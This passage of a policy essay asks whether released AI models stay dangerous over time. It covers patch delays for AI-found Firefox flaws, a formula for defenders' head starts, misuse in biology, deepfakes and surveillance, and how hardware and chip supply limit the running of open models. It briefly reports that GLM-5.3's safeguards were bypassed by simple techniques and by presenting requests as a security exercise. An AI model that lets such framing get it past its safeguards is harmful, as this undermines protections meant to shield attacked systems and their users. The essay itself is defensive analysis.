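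The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second flaw, which was then neither public nor fixed. Epoch AI reported it, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make later attacks harder. The test therefore led to better defences, but only after the model had beaten the existing ones six times.

### How long users wait for a fix

For the 18 Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median time between a fix becoming visible and Mozilla releasing it was 19 days. That is fast compared with businesses, which typically take many weeks or months to repair a flaw in their systems. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates fleets of office computers, takes about seven days to offer a fix to 90% of them and forces a restart only on day 11.

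Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If a fix becomes visible at a random time and ships in the next weekly release, users wait three and a half days for it on average, and about five in seven fixes are visible for more than two days before release. GLM-5.3 never needed more than two days in Epoch AI's tests, so weekly updates shorten the delay but often still leave attackers enough time. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship them. This would remove much of the delay for software like Firefox, but it would help less with software such as Windows, where attackers can study the finished update.

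Security fixes take longest to reach equipment that people rarely or never update. A hospital can't always switch off a machine on the day a fix comes out, and medical devices and factory control systems may have to wait for a fixed maintenance period or depend on the manufacturer for every change. Many cheap internet-connected devices are just as hard to patch.

A device that never gets another update becomes easier to attack over time. Every year, developers publish more fixes for the kinds of software it runs, and each one may describe a flaw that the device still has. A model released in 2026 could be more dangerous to that device in 2036 than it is today, even though the model won't have improved, because attackers will have a longer list of flaws to give it.

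Xiao and colleagues suggest reducing the number of flaws as a more lasting remedy. Developers can rewrite critical parts of a program in languages such as Rust, which rule out some common kinds of mistake, or add protections that defeat a whole class of attack. This resembles the design change that held up in Firefox. The work is slow, though, and even Mozilla, which has led the industry in adopting Rust, says it can't stop everything to rewrite decades of older code.

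### The chance that defenders finish first

Commey offers a formula for how much a head start is worth. Selected defenders get a model at once, and everyone else gets it after τ years. The defenders take a random time, averaging 1/μ years, to put their protection in place, so μ is their deployment rate. As before, λ is the rate at which a capable attacker would find a substitute. The head start succeeds if the defenders finish before the attacker finds a substitute and before the public release.

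The chance that the defenders finish at about time t is proportional to μe^(−μt), and the chance that the attacker still has no substitute at that time is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up the results from time 0 to τ gives

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The fraction is the chance that the defenders would beat the attacker if there were no deadline. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side has finished by the deadline. If defenders take three months on average (μ = 4), λ is 0.95 and the head start is half a year, the defenders' chance of winning in time is 0.81 × 0.92, or about 74%.

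| Average time to deploy protection | μ | Two-week head start | Six-month head start | Head start with no end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 52 | 85% | 98% | 98% |
| Three months | 4 | 14% | 74% | 81% |
| Five months (Commey's baseline) | 2.5 | 9% | 60% | 72% |
| Two years | 0.5 | 2% | 18% | 34% |

The two-week column matches what Z.ai did in August 2026, when it announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company gave selected security partners access during that time while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in Linux. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

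Two weeks is enough to find many flaws, but on these assumptions it protects a system only if the defender can deploy repairs within days. The safeguards added little protection. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Ament and colleagues described their work to the model as a security exercise and didn't trigger the safeguards.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of such attacks. Anthropic still could not control how long the Glasswing partners' head start lasted. It effectively ended for everyone when Z.ai published a comparable model about five months after Mythos Preview. With μ at 4, the chance of a comparable release within five months is 71%. The head start was shorter for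 the roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic added in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Future head starts may be even shorter, since AISI found that open models were catching up faster in cyber skills than they had in 2025.

A 74% chance for one defender can also make a group of defenders look safer than it is. Suppose ten organisations each take three months on average to finish, independently of one another, and one attacker is looking for any that are unprotected. With a six-month head start, the chance that all ten finish in time is only about 16%. Nine successes are still worth having if the organisations are hospitals that each hold their own patients' records, but if they all supply one power grid, a single failure could be enough to disrupt it.

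The formula describes a single race, but in the patch gap a new race starts with every fix. Suppose that, on average, a device installs a fix after ten days and an attacker needs two days to turn it into a working attack. With no deadline, the device is patched before the attack is ready one time in six. Until the maker releases the fix, the user can't install it, however promptly they update.

Commey's deployment rates, like the substitution rates, are illustrative rather than measured. The formula also assumes that the protection works and that no selected defender leaks the model. It is most useful for showing that we can't judge a head start by its length without knowing how fast the defenders can act. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average and attackers find a substitute in three months. A one-year head start then succeeds 11% of the time, as does an unlimited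 one.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

These tests measure what models can do, not how often criminals use them. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

It is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool and for investigators to notice. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 on their own machines leaves no record with a provider, so an investigator might never learn which model they used. Attackers had begun using open tools before then. Axios mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government, and the security company Dream says the attackers used open-source AI agents.

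Defenders have used open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests. If open models make defenders much faster, a model that helps attackers could also help defenders make it obsolete as an attack tool. Nobody has yet measured whether open models help attackers or defenders more.

### Harms that no update can fix

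On this evidence, defences do make released models obsolete for exploiting old flaws in software whose makers have the staff to repair it and can deliver the repairs quickly. Someone who uses Mythos Preview on the Firefox of 2030 will probably find few of the flaws that it found in 2026. For newly published fixes, such obsolescence is only a reasonable hope, and it depends on developers closing the patch gap. There is little reason to expect it for neglected devices. Other fields have no equivalent of an automatic update, so any hope there depends on slower measures.

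In biology, the closest thing to a patch is a vaccine, which usually protects against one disease, much as a patch repairs one flaw. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was extraordinarily fast, and people then had to make and distribute billions of doses. Toner suggests broader measures, such as vaccines that work against many viruses, stockpiles of protective equipment and better systems for detecting outbreaks. These would help whichever model a pathogen's maker had used.

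One biological defence resembles a software update. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders, and a new screening rule could take effect without millions of people doing anything. But a customer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. The largest trial found no clear advantage for novices using models from that year, so the buffer may be longer than Toner feared. But biological defences are much harder to test than a browser. Epoch AI could attack six versions of Firefox in six weeks and tell Mozilla what had failed. Nobody can safely release a pathogen to test a country's defences, so a government could wrongly believe for years that old models had become harmless.

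How well defences work against fake imagery depends largely on whether the harm comes from deceiving people. Bernardi and colleagues list several defences against faked political images, including tools that detect AI-made pictures, records of where genuine photographs came from, and campaigns that teach people to be sceptical. A frozen image generator gives developers of detection tools a fixed target, so its pictures may well become easier to detect. If the fakes still distort an election, a country can in extreme cases rerun it, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done after disputed votes.

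Scepticism also does harm, however, because once people know that any picture may be fake, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Bernardi and colleagues call this the "liar's dividend", and it would remain even if every old image generator stopped working.

Detection does much less for someone whose classmates pass round a fake nude picture of them. The humiliation is no smaller when everyone knows the picture is fake. Websites can remove such pictures and courts can punish the people who make them, which may reduce how often this happens. But websites can't remove pictures that people share privately.

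Surveillance is even harder to defend against, because the people who need protection often can't install it. A messaging company can send better encryption to every user so that an old model can't read their messages, but no update can change a person's face or voice. A model that can pick someone out of street-camera footage in 2026 could do the same in 2046, and could also search any footage the authorities had kept from the years between.

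The main defence is therefore a law against such searches, a form of what Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. The law works only if it is enforced, and the government responsible for enforcing it may be the one conducting the searches. Even after thirty years, a later government could lift the ban, and the old model would work as well as it did when it was released.

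## Hardware and cost data: how far compute limits use

A model that can pick out faces in 2026 will still be able to in 2046 only if someone has a machine to run it on. Copying the weights of a large open model costs almost nothing, but the chips that run it cost far more than most people can afford. So far this obstacle has usually shrunk with time, but it would grow if chips became scarce or factories stopped making them.

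### Why a downloaded model may not run

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the computer has to read many of the model's weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. Ordinary computer memory is slow for this, so AI chips have their own very fast memory, commonly 80 gigabytes per chip.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is much too big for one such chip. According to Kimi (2026), Moonshot's product site, it has 2.8 trillion weights. Each takes up 4 bits, and a byte is 8 bits:

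2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

1,400 GB ÷ 80 GB = 17.5, so at least 18 chips

The real minimum is a little higher. vLLM (2025), the project behind a widely used program for running models, explains that K3's number format adds a scaling factor for every 32 weights. If each factor takes 8 bits, the weights take up about 1.49 terabytes, which requires 19 chips. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, which can be up to a million tokens long.

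Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more chips because large groups of closely connected chips serve many users more cheaply, but the model can run on fewer. Newer chips also have more memory. Kimi's page for the published weights lists as compatible one Dell server, which has eight Nvidia B300 chips with 288 gigabytes each. A single machine can therefore hold K3, though such a machine costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

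Some open models need far less. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion weights and runs on one 80-gigabyte chip, and a smaller model that needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming cards have.

| Model | Weights | Memory for the weights | 80 GB chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019), at 16 bits per weight | 1.5 billion | 3 GB | 1, or almost any laptop |
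| gpt-oss-20b (2025) | 21 billion | 14 GB | 1, or a 16 GB gaming card |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 117 billion | 63 GB | 1 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB or slightly more | 18 to 19 at least, 64 recommended |

A user willing to accept slower output can manage with much less fast memory than the table suggests. K3 divides most of its weights into 896 groups called experts and uses only 16 of them for each token. In all, it uses 104 billion weights per token, or about 52 gigabytes. The rest can be kept in slower storage, but they must remain available because the next token may need different experts.

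An ordinary computer that reads K3 from a solid-state drive at 5 gigabytes a second would take about 10 seconds per token. A reply of 10,000 tokens, including the reasoning K3 always writes out before it answers, would take 29 hours. A server with two terabytes of ordinary memory that reads 400 gigabytes a second could write the same reply in about 22 minutes. These are best-case times because they count only reading the weights, and the user would also need software that supports K3 on such a machine. Still, they show that "unusable" usually means too slow or too expensive for a given purpose.

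Most people would spend less by paying someone else to run the model. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, a private group of 64 chips costs $192 an hour, or about $1.7 million a year. The group would have to generate 12.8 million tokens every hour to match Moonshot's price, ignoring what Moonshot charges for input.

The hardware barrier therefore does little to stop ordinary use of a large open model. It mainly stops private use by people who don't want a host to see their requests or whom no host will serve. A host can monitor or refuse requests, as the developer of a closed model can, but it has less control because any company with the chips can host K3, and a customer refused by one host can try another.

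Commey allows for this barrier by separating the date of a release from the date when a given person can use it. For a model as demanding as K3, access starts only when that person can also get the hardware. Call this delay ℓ. The release adds nothing until then, and afterwards it adds what it would have added anyway at that date, so the total falls from 1/(λ+ρ) to

e^(−(λ+ρ)ℓ)/(λ+ρ)

With λ at 0.95 and ρ at 0.05, a two-year wait for the chips cuts the total from one year of access to 0.14 of a year, because a smaller model that does the same job will probably have come out by then. The formula is too optimistic if the substitute needs the same scarce chips, since the person then has to wait for chips to run it too.

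### The access effect and the performance effect

Hardware barriers have usually fallen quickly. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out what follows from this, adapting earlier work on how much data models need. They start with the money a developer spends on computing. The price of hardware determines how many calculations that money buys, and the quality of the developer's methods determines how good a model those calculations produce. If i is the money spent, f_h converts money into calculations and f_a converts calculations into performance, then performance is

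p = f_a(f_h(i))

As both conversions improve over time, a given level of performance gets cheaper each year, so more people can reach it (the access effect). The same budget also buys better performance each year, so the biggest spenders can exceed what they achieved before (the performance effect).

In an invented example, training a model with some new ability costs $1 billion today, and the cost falls by two-thirds every year. A leading company spends $400 million on each model, a smaller company $20 million and a hobbyist $20,000.

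| Years from now | Cost of the ability | Who can now afford to train it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | Nobody |
| 1 | $333 million | The leading company |
| 4 | $12 million | The smaller company |
| 10 | $17,000 | The hobbyist |

In year four, when the smaller company catches up with this ability, the leading company's $400 million buys as much as $32 billion would have bought at the start. The leader has probably found several newer abilities by then that the smaller company can't afford. On this account, capabilities keep spreading, but the gap between leaders and followers doesn't close.

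Pilz and colleagues cite research showing that the computing power available per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and that better methods halved the calculations needed for a standard image-recognition task about every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the task's cost about 160-fold in four years. The actual cost fell even more, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or at least 200-fold.

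The leaders' advantage shrinks when performance on a task approaches its maximum. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer helps, and everyone else catches up. Pilz and colleagues note that face recognition has also reached very low error rates, down to one in 1,000 on one set of photographs. For such tasks, people will eventually be able to run something close to the best available model on cheap hardware, and better models won't make the old ones irrelevant.

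All this concerns the cost of training. It supports the part of the irreversibility premise that depends on rediscovery, because even if everyone deleted every copy of a model, training another would get cheaper each year. For a model that is already public, only the hardware half of the argument applies directly. K3 will still need about 1.4 terabytes in 2036 unless someone compresses it, which usually lowers quality. Better methods produce smaller new models that can do the same work, but they don't shrink the old file.

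### What one gaming card can run

In 2025 Epoch AI found that open models small enough to run on a single high-end gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 52 on an index of general ability. In July 2025 a version of Qwen3 with 31 billion weights scored 53, though it was four points behind o1 on a test of graduate-level science questions.

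Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in real work may be longer. Its data also end in August 2025, before the release of models that can carry out long tasks by themselves. Osman (2026) gave a more recent and less optimistic forecast in *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk to software engineers, predicting that one RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was already four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber skills, so models running on the card would be about two years behind in that field. Although this is one practitioner's guess rather than a measurement, a lag of one to two years seems more likely than six months for demanding work.

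Epoch AI's data also suggest that the progress came from better training. Three models of nearly the same size, with 14 or 15 billion weights, scored 13 on the general index in April 2024, 28 in December 2024 and 45 in April 2025. All three needed about the same amount of memory, so someone who bought a graphics card in 2024 could run them all without buying anything new.

Prices for hosted models have also fallen. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or by a factor of at least 3.3 a year on average, although the drop varied greatly between tasks.

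Cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) show how much costs can vary between models. AISI estimates that an attempt at its simulated attack on a company network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, DeepSeek's model completed much less of the attack. It is fairer to compare costs on the separate tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time. Those cost $12.50 per task with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, about a forty-fifth as much.

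These are all advertised prices, which include profit margins and perhaps discounts to win customers. They are a better guide to what a user pays than to how many chips the work takes. If hosts temporarily sell below cost, prices can fall and then rise again without any change in the hardware.

### Could scarcity reverse the trend?

Computing power showed signs of becoming scarce in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, even though the largest cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out.

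A shortage like this could make private use harder. Someone who wants to run an open model at home needs a graphics card with plenty of memory, and may have to compete for it with companies that can pay more. But the shortage comes from growing demand, and the cloud companies' spending adds to the total capacity for running models. The shortage would probably mainly shift use from people's own machines towards hosts. Hosts would then have more influence over who does what with a model, but the capability would still be available.

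Governments can also create scarcity on purpose. The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, issued a rule in November to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is based there. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on, but it exempts qualifying American companies from this requirement.

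If the rule leaves Chinese developers with less computing power for training, it will slow the arrival of new open models without affecting existing copies of K3. A hospital in Germany that runs K3 on its own server can carry on as before. Slower releases would also make K3 matter for longer, because replacements would arrive later. If Moonshot were the only source of substitutes and released them at random times, on average twice a year, 14% of the effect of a release would remain after one year. If the rule cut that average to one release a year, 37% would remain. This is a reason not to rely on a rule against training to undo a past release.

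Chip controls are better at limiting training and large-scale use than at stopping individuals, because K3 fits in one server and people own gaming cards for reasons unrelated to AI. A government could in principle collect the cards too, as the occupation authorities collected guns in Japan, but that would also take away the machines people use for games, film editing and engineering.

### How long chips last

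A lasting reversal would require old chips to wear out without being replaced. There is little evidence on how fast chips wear out, because companies usually replace them when better ones arrive rather than when they fail. Large cloud companies write off their servers over about five or six years, but this is an accounting estimate of how long the machines will be worth using.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) contains some of the best published data on chip failures. During 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times and faults in the chips' memory another 72 times. If every fault had destroyed a chip, the annual loss would have been about 9%. The true loss was presumably lower, since technicians can fix some faults by restarting or repairing a machine. Training also works chips very hard, so lighter use may cause fewer failures.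 But Meta's chips were fairly new, and the failure rate may rise as parts age.

Titan, an American supercomputer that began work in 2012, provides a longer record. In *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020), George Ostrouchov and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 chip-years from Titan's 18,688 graphics chips. Titan ran for nearly seven years, but its operators had to repair the graphics units in three rounds. A chip's lifespan depended strongly on how well the cooling system removed its heat. Someone who wanted to keep chips going for decades could therefore run them gently, keep them cool and store unused spares.

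Titan is also evidence that K3 does not need the most advanced hardware. Each of Titan's chips had 6 gigabytes of memory, so together they had about 112 terabytes, enough to hold K3 about 80 times. Nobody has written the software to run K3 on chips that old, and running it would be slow and waste a great deal of electricity. But a single machine already had enough memory in 2012 to hold one of 2026's largest open models. If the world lost only its newest chip factories, it could still build enough hardware to run K3.

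### How few companies can make advanced chips

The newest chip factories would be hard to replace if they were lost, because only a few companies have the technology they depend on. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. Only TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States make the most advanced processors, and TSMC makes most of those used for AI. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron supply nearly all the fast memory that sits beside these processors.

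Much of the skill seems to be tacit. In July 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first advanced factory in Arizona from 2024 to 2025 because it couldn't find enough workers with the skills to install the equipment, even though it had the designs, the money and government support. It planned to send experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local workers. The delay resembles Fogbank but was milder, because the people who knew the work were still employed elsewhere and could teach it. The factory was making chips by the end of 2024.

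If all such factories closed for good, forgetting would be a bigger problem than at a plant that keeps running. After fifteen years, a new team might need many years to make chips like those of 2026, though it probably wouldn't have to start from nothing. Many more companies can make older kinds of chip, and China's SMIC has made fairly advanced ones without ASML's newest machines.

Open models are also becoming less dependent on any one chipmaker. Moonshot says it chose K3's number format to be compatible with a broad range of hardware. OpenAI prepared gpt-oss with help from Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras and Groq, and published code for running it on Apple computers. The invented Heron model, which could run only on one company's chips, would be unusual among popular releases today.

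### If production stopped

Suppose that every factory stopped making AI chips, gaming cards and fast memory at the start of 2027, but the electricity supply and everything else continued. The world starts with 10 million working AI chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. This number and the rates of loss below are only illustrative. The middle rate is calculated from Meta's data by treating every fault as permanent.

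| Chips lost each year | Working after 1 year | After 5 years | After 15 years | Groups of 64 after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 86% | 63% | 99,000 |
| 9% | 91% | 62% | 24% | 38,000 |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 4% | 5,500 |

After one year, people could still run every released model. Prices would rise first, as companies competed for chips that nobody could replace. Some companies would probably put off training new models so that they could serve paying customers, and large users would outbid many small ones.

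After five years, running K3 would still be easy for a government or a large company. Its operators would have to keep replacing faulty chips, since a group of 64 loses about six in the first year at a 9% failure rate, but they could take parts from other machines. Training could also continue, because even a third of the original chips would be enough for many clusters of 100,000. If better methods kept cutting the computing needed to match a given model by a factor of three a year, which is Barnett's low figure, it would take 243 times less after five years. Progress might well slow, because researchers test new methods with large experiments, but the gains in small models of constant size suggest that it wouldn't stop.

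The number of chips still working after fifteen years depends heavily on the rate of loss. At 20% a year, about 350,000 would be left worldwide, and a single training run on 100,000 chips would use more than a quarter of them. Few governments could justify that, and the largest training runs might end. Thousands of places could still run K3 if someone had maintained the connecting equipment and the software. Assuming a constant rate of loss is probably optimistic over so long a period, because old parts tend to fail around the same time.

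Smaller models would last even longer. If chips failed independently at a rate of 9% a year, a person who put aside 17 in 2027 would have about a 99% chance that at least one still worked in 2042, and one is enough to run gpt-oss-120b. Millions of old gaming cards and laptops could run gpt-oss-20b or GPT-2. Makers of simpler chips could also design new machines for these models. There's no plausible date at which a halt in advanced chip production alone would make models of this size unusable.

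Large-scale use would disappear first. A million separate installations of K3, at 64 chips each, would take 64 million chips, more than six times the imagined stock. The 150,000 installations possible in 2027 could serve many more than 150,000 people, because each can serve many people at once. But a company that wanted to run millions of AI agents continuously would feel the shortage within a year or two, long before anyone who needed an occasional answer.

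A compute shortage would limit some dangerous uses of AI much more than others. Sorting through every private message in a country takes a lot of computing every day, so a shortage would limit it. A shortage would also limit defenders. Pilz and colleagues point out that one advantage large developers have over an attacker with a similar model is that they can run more copies of it, and run them faster. Making a fake nude picture of a classmate takes a few seconds on a laptop, so even fifteen years without new chips would hardly reduce the number of people who could do it.
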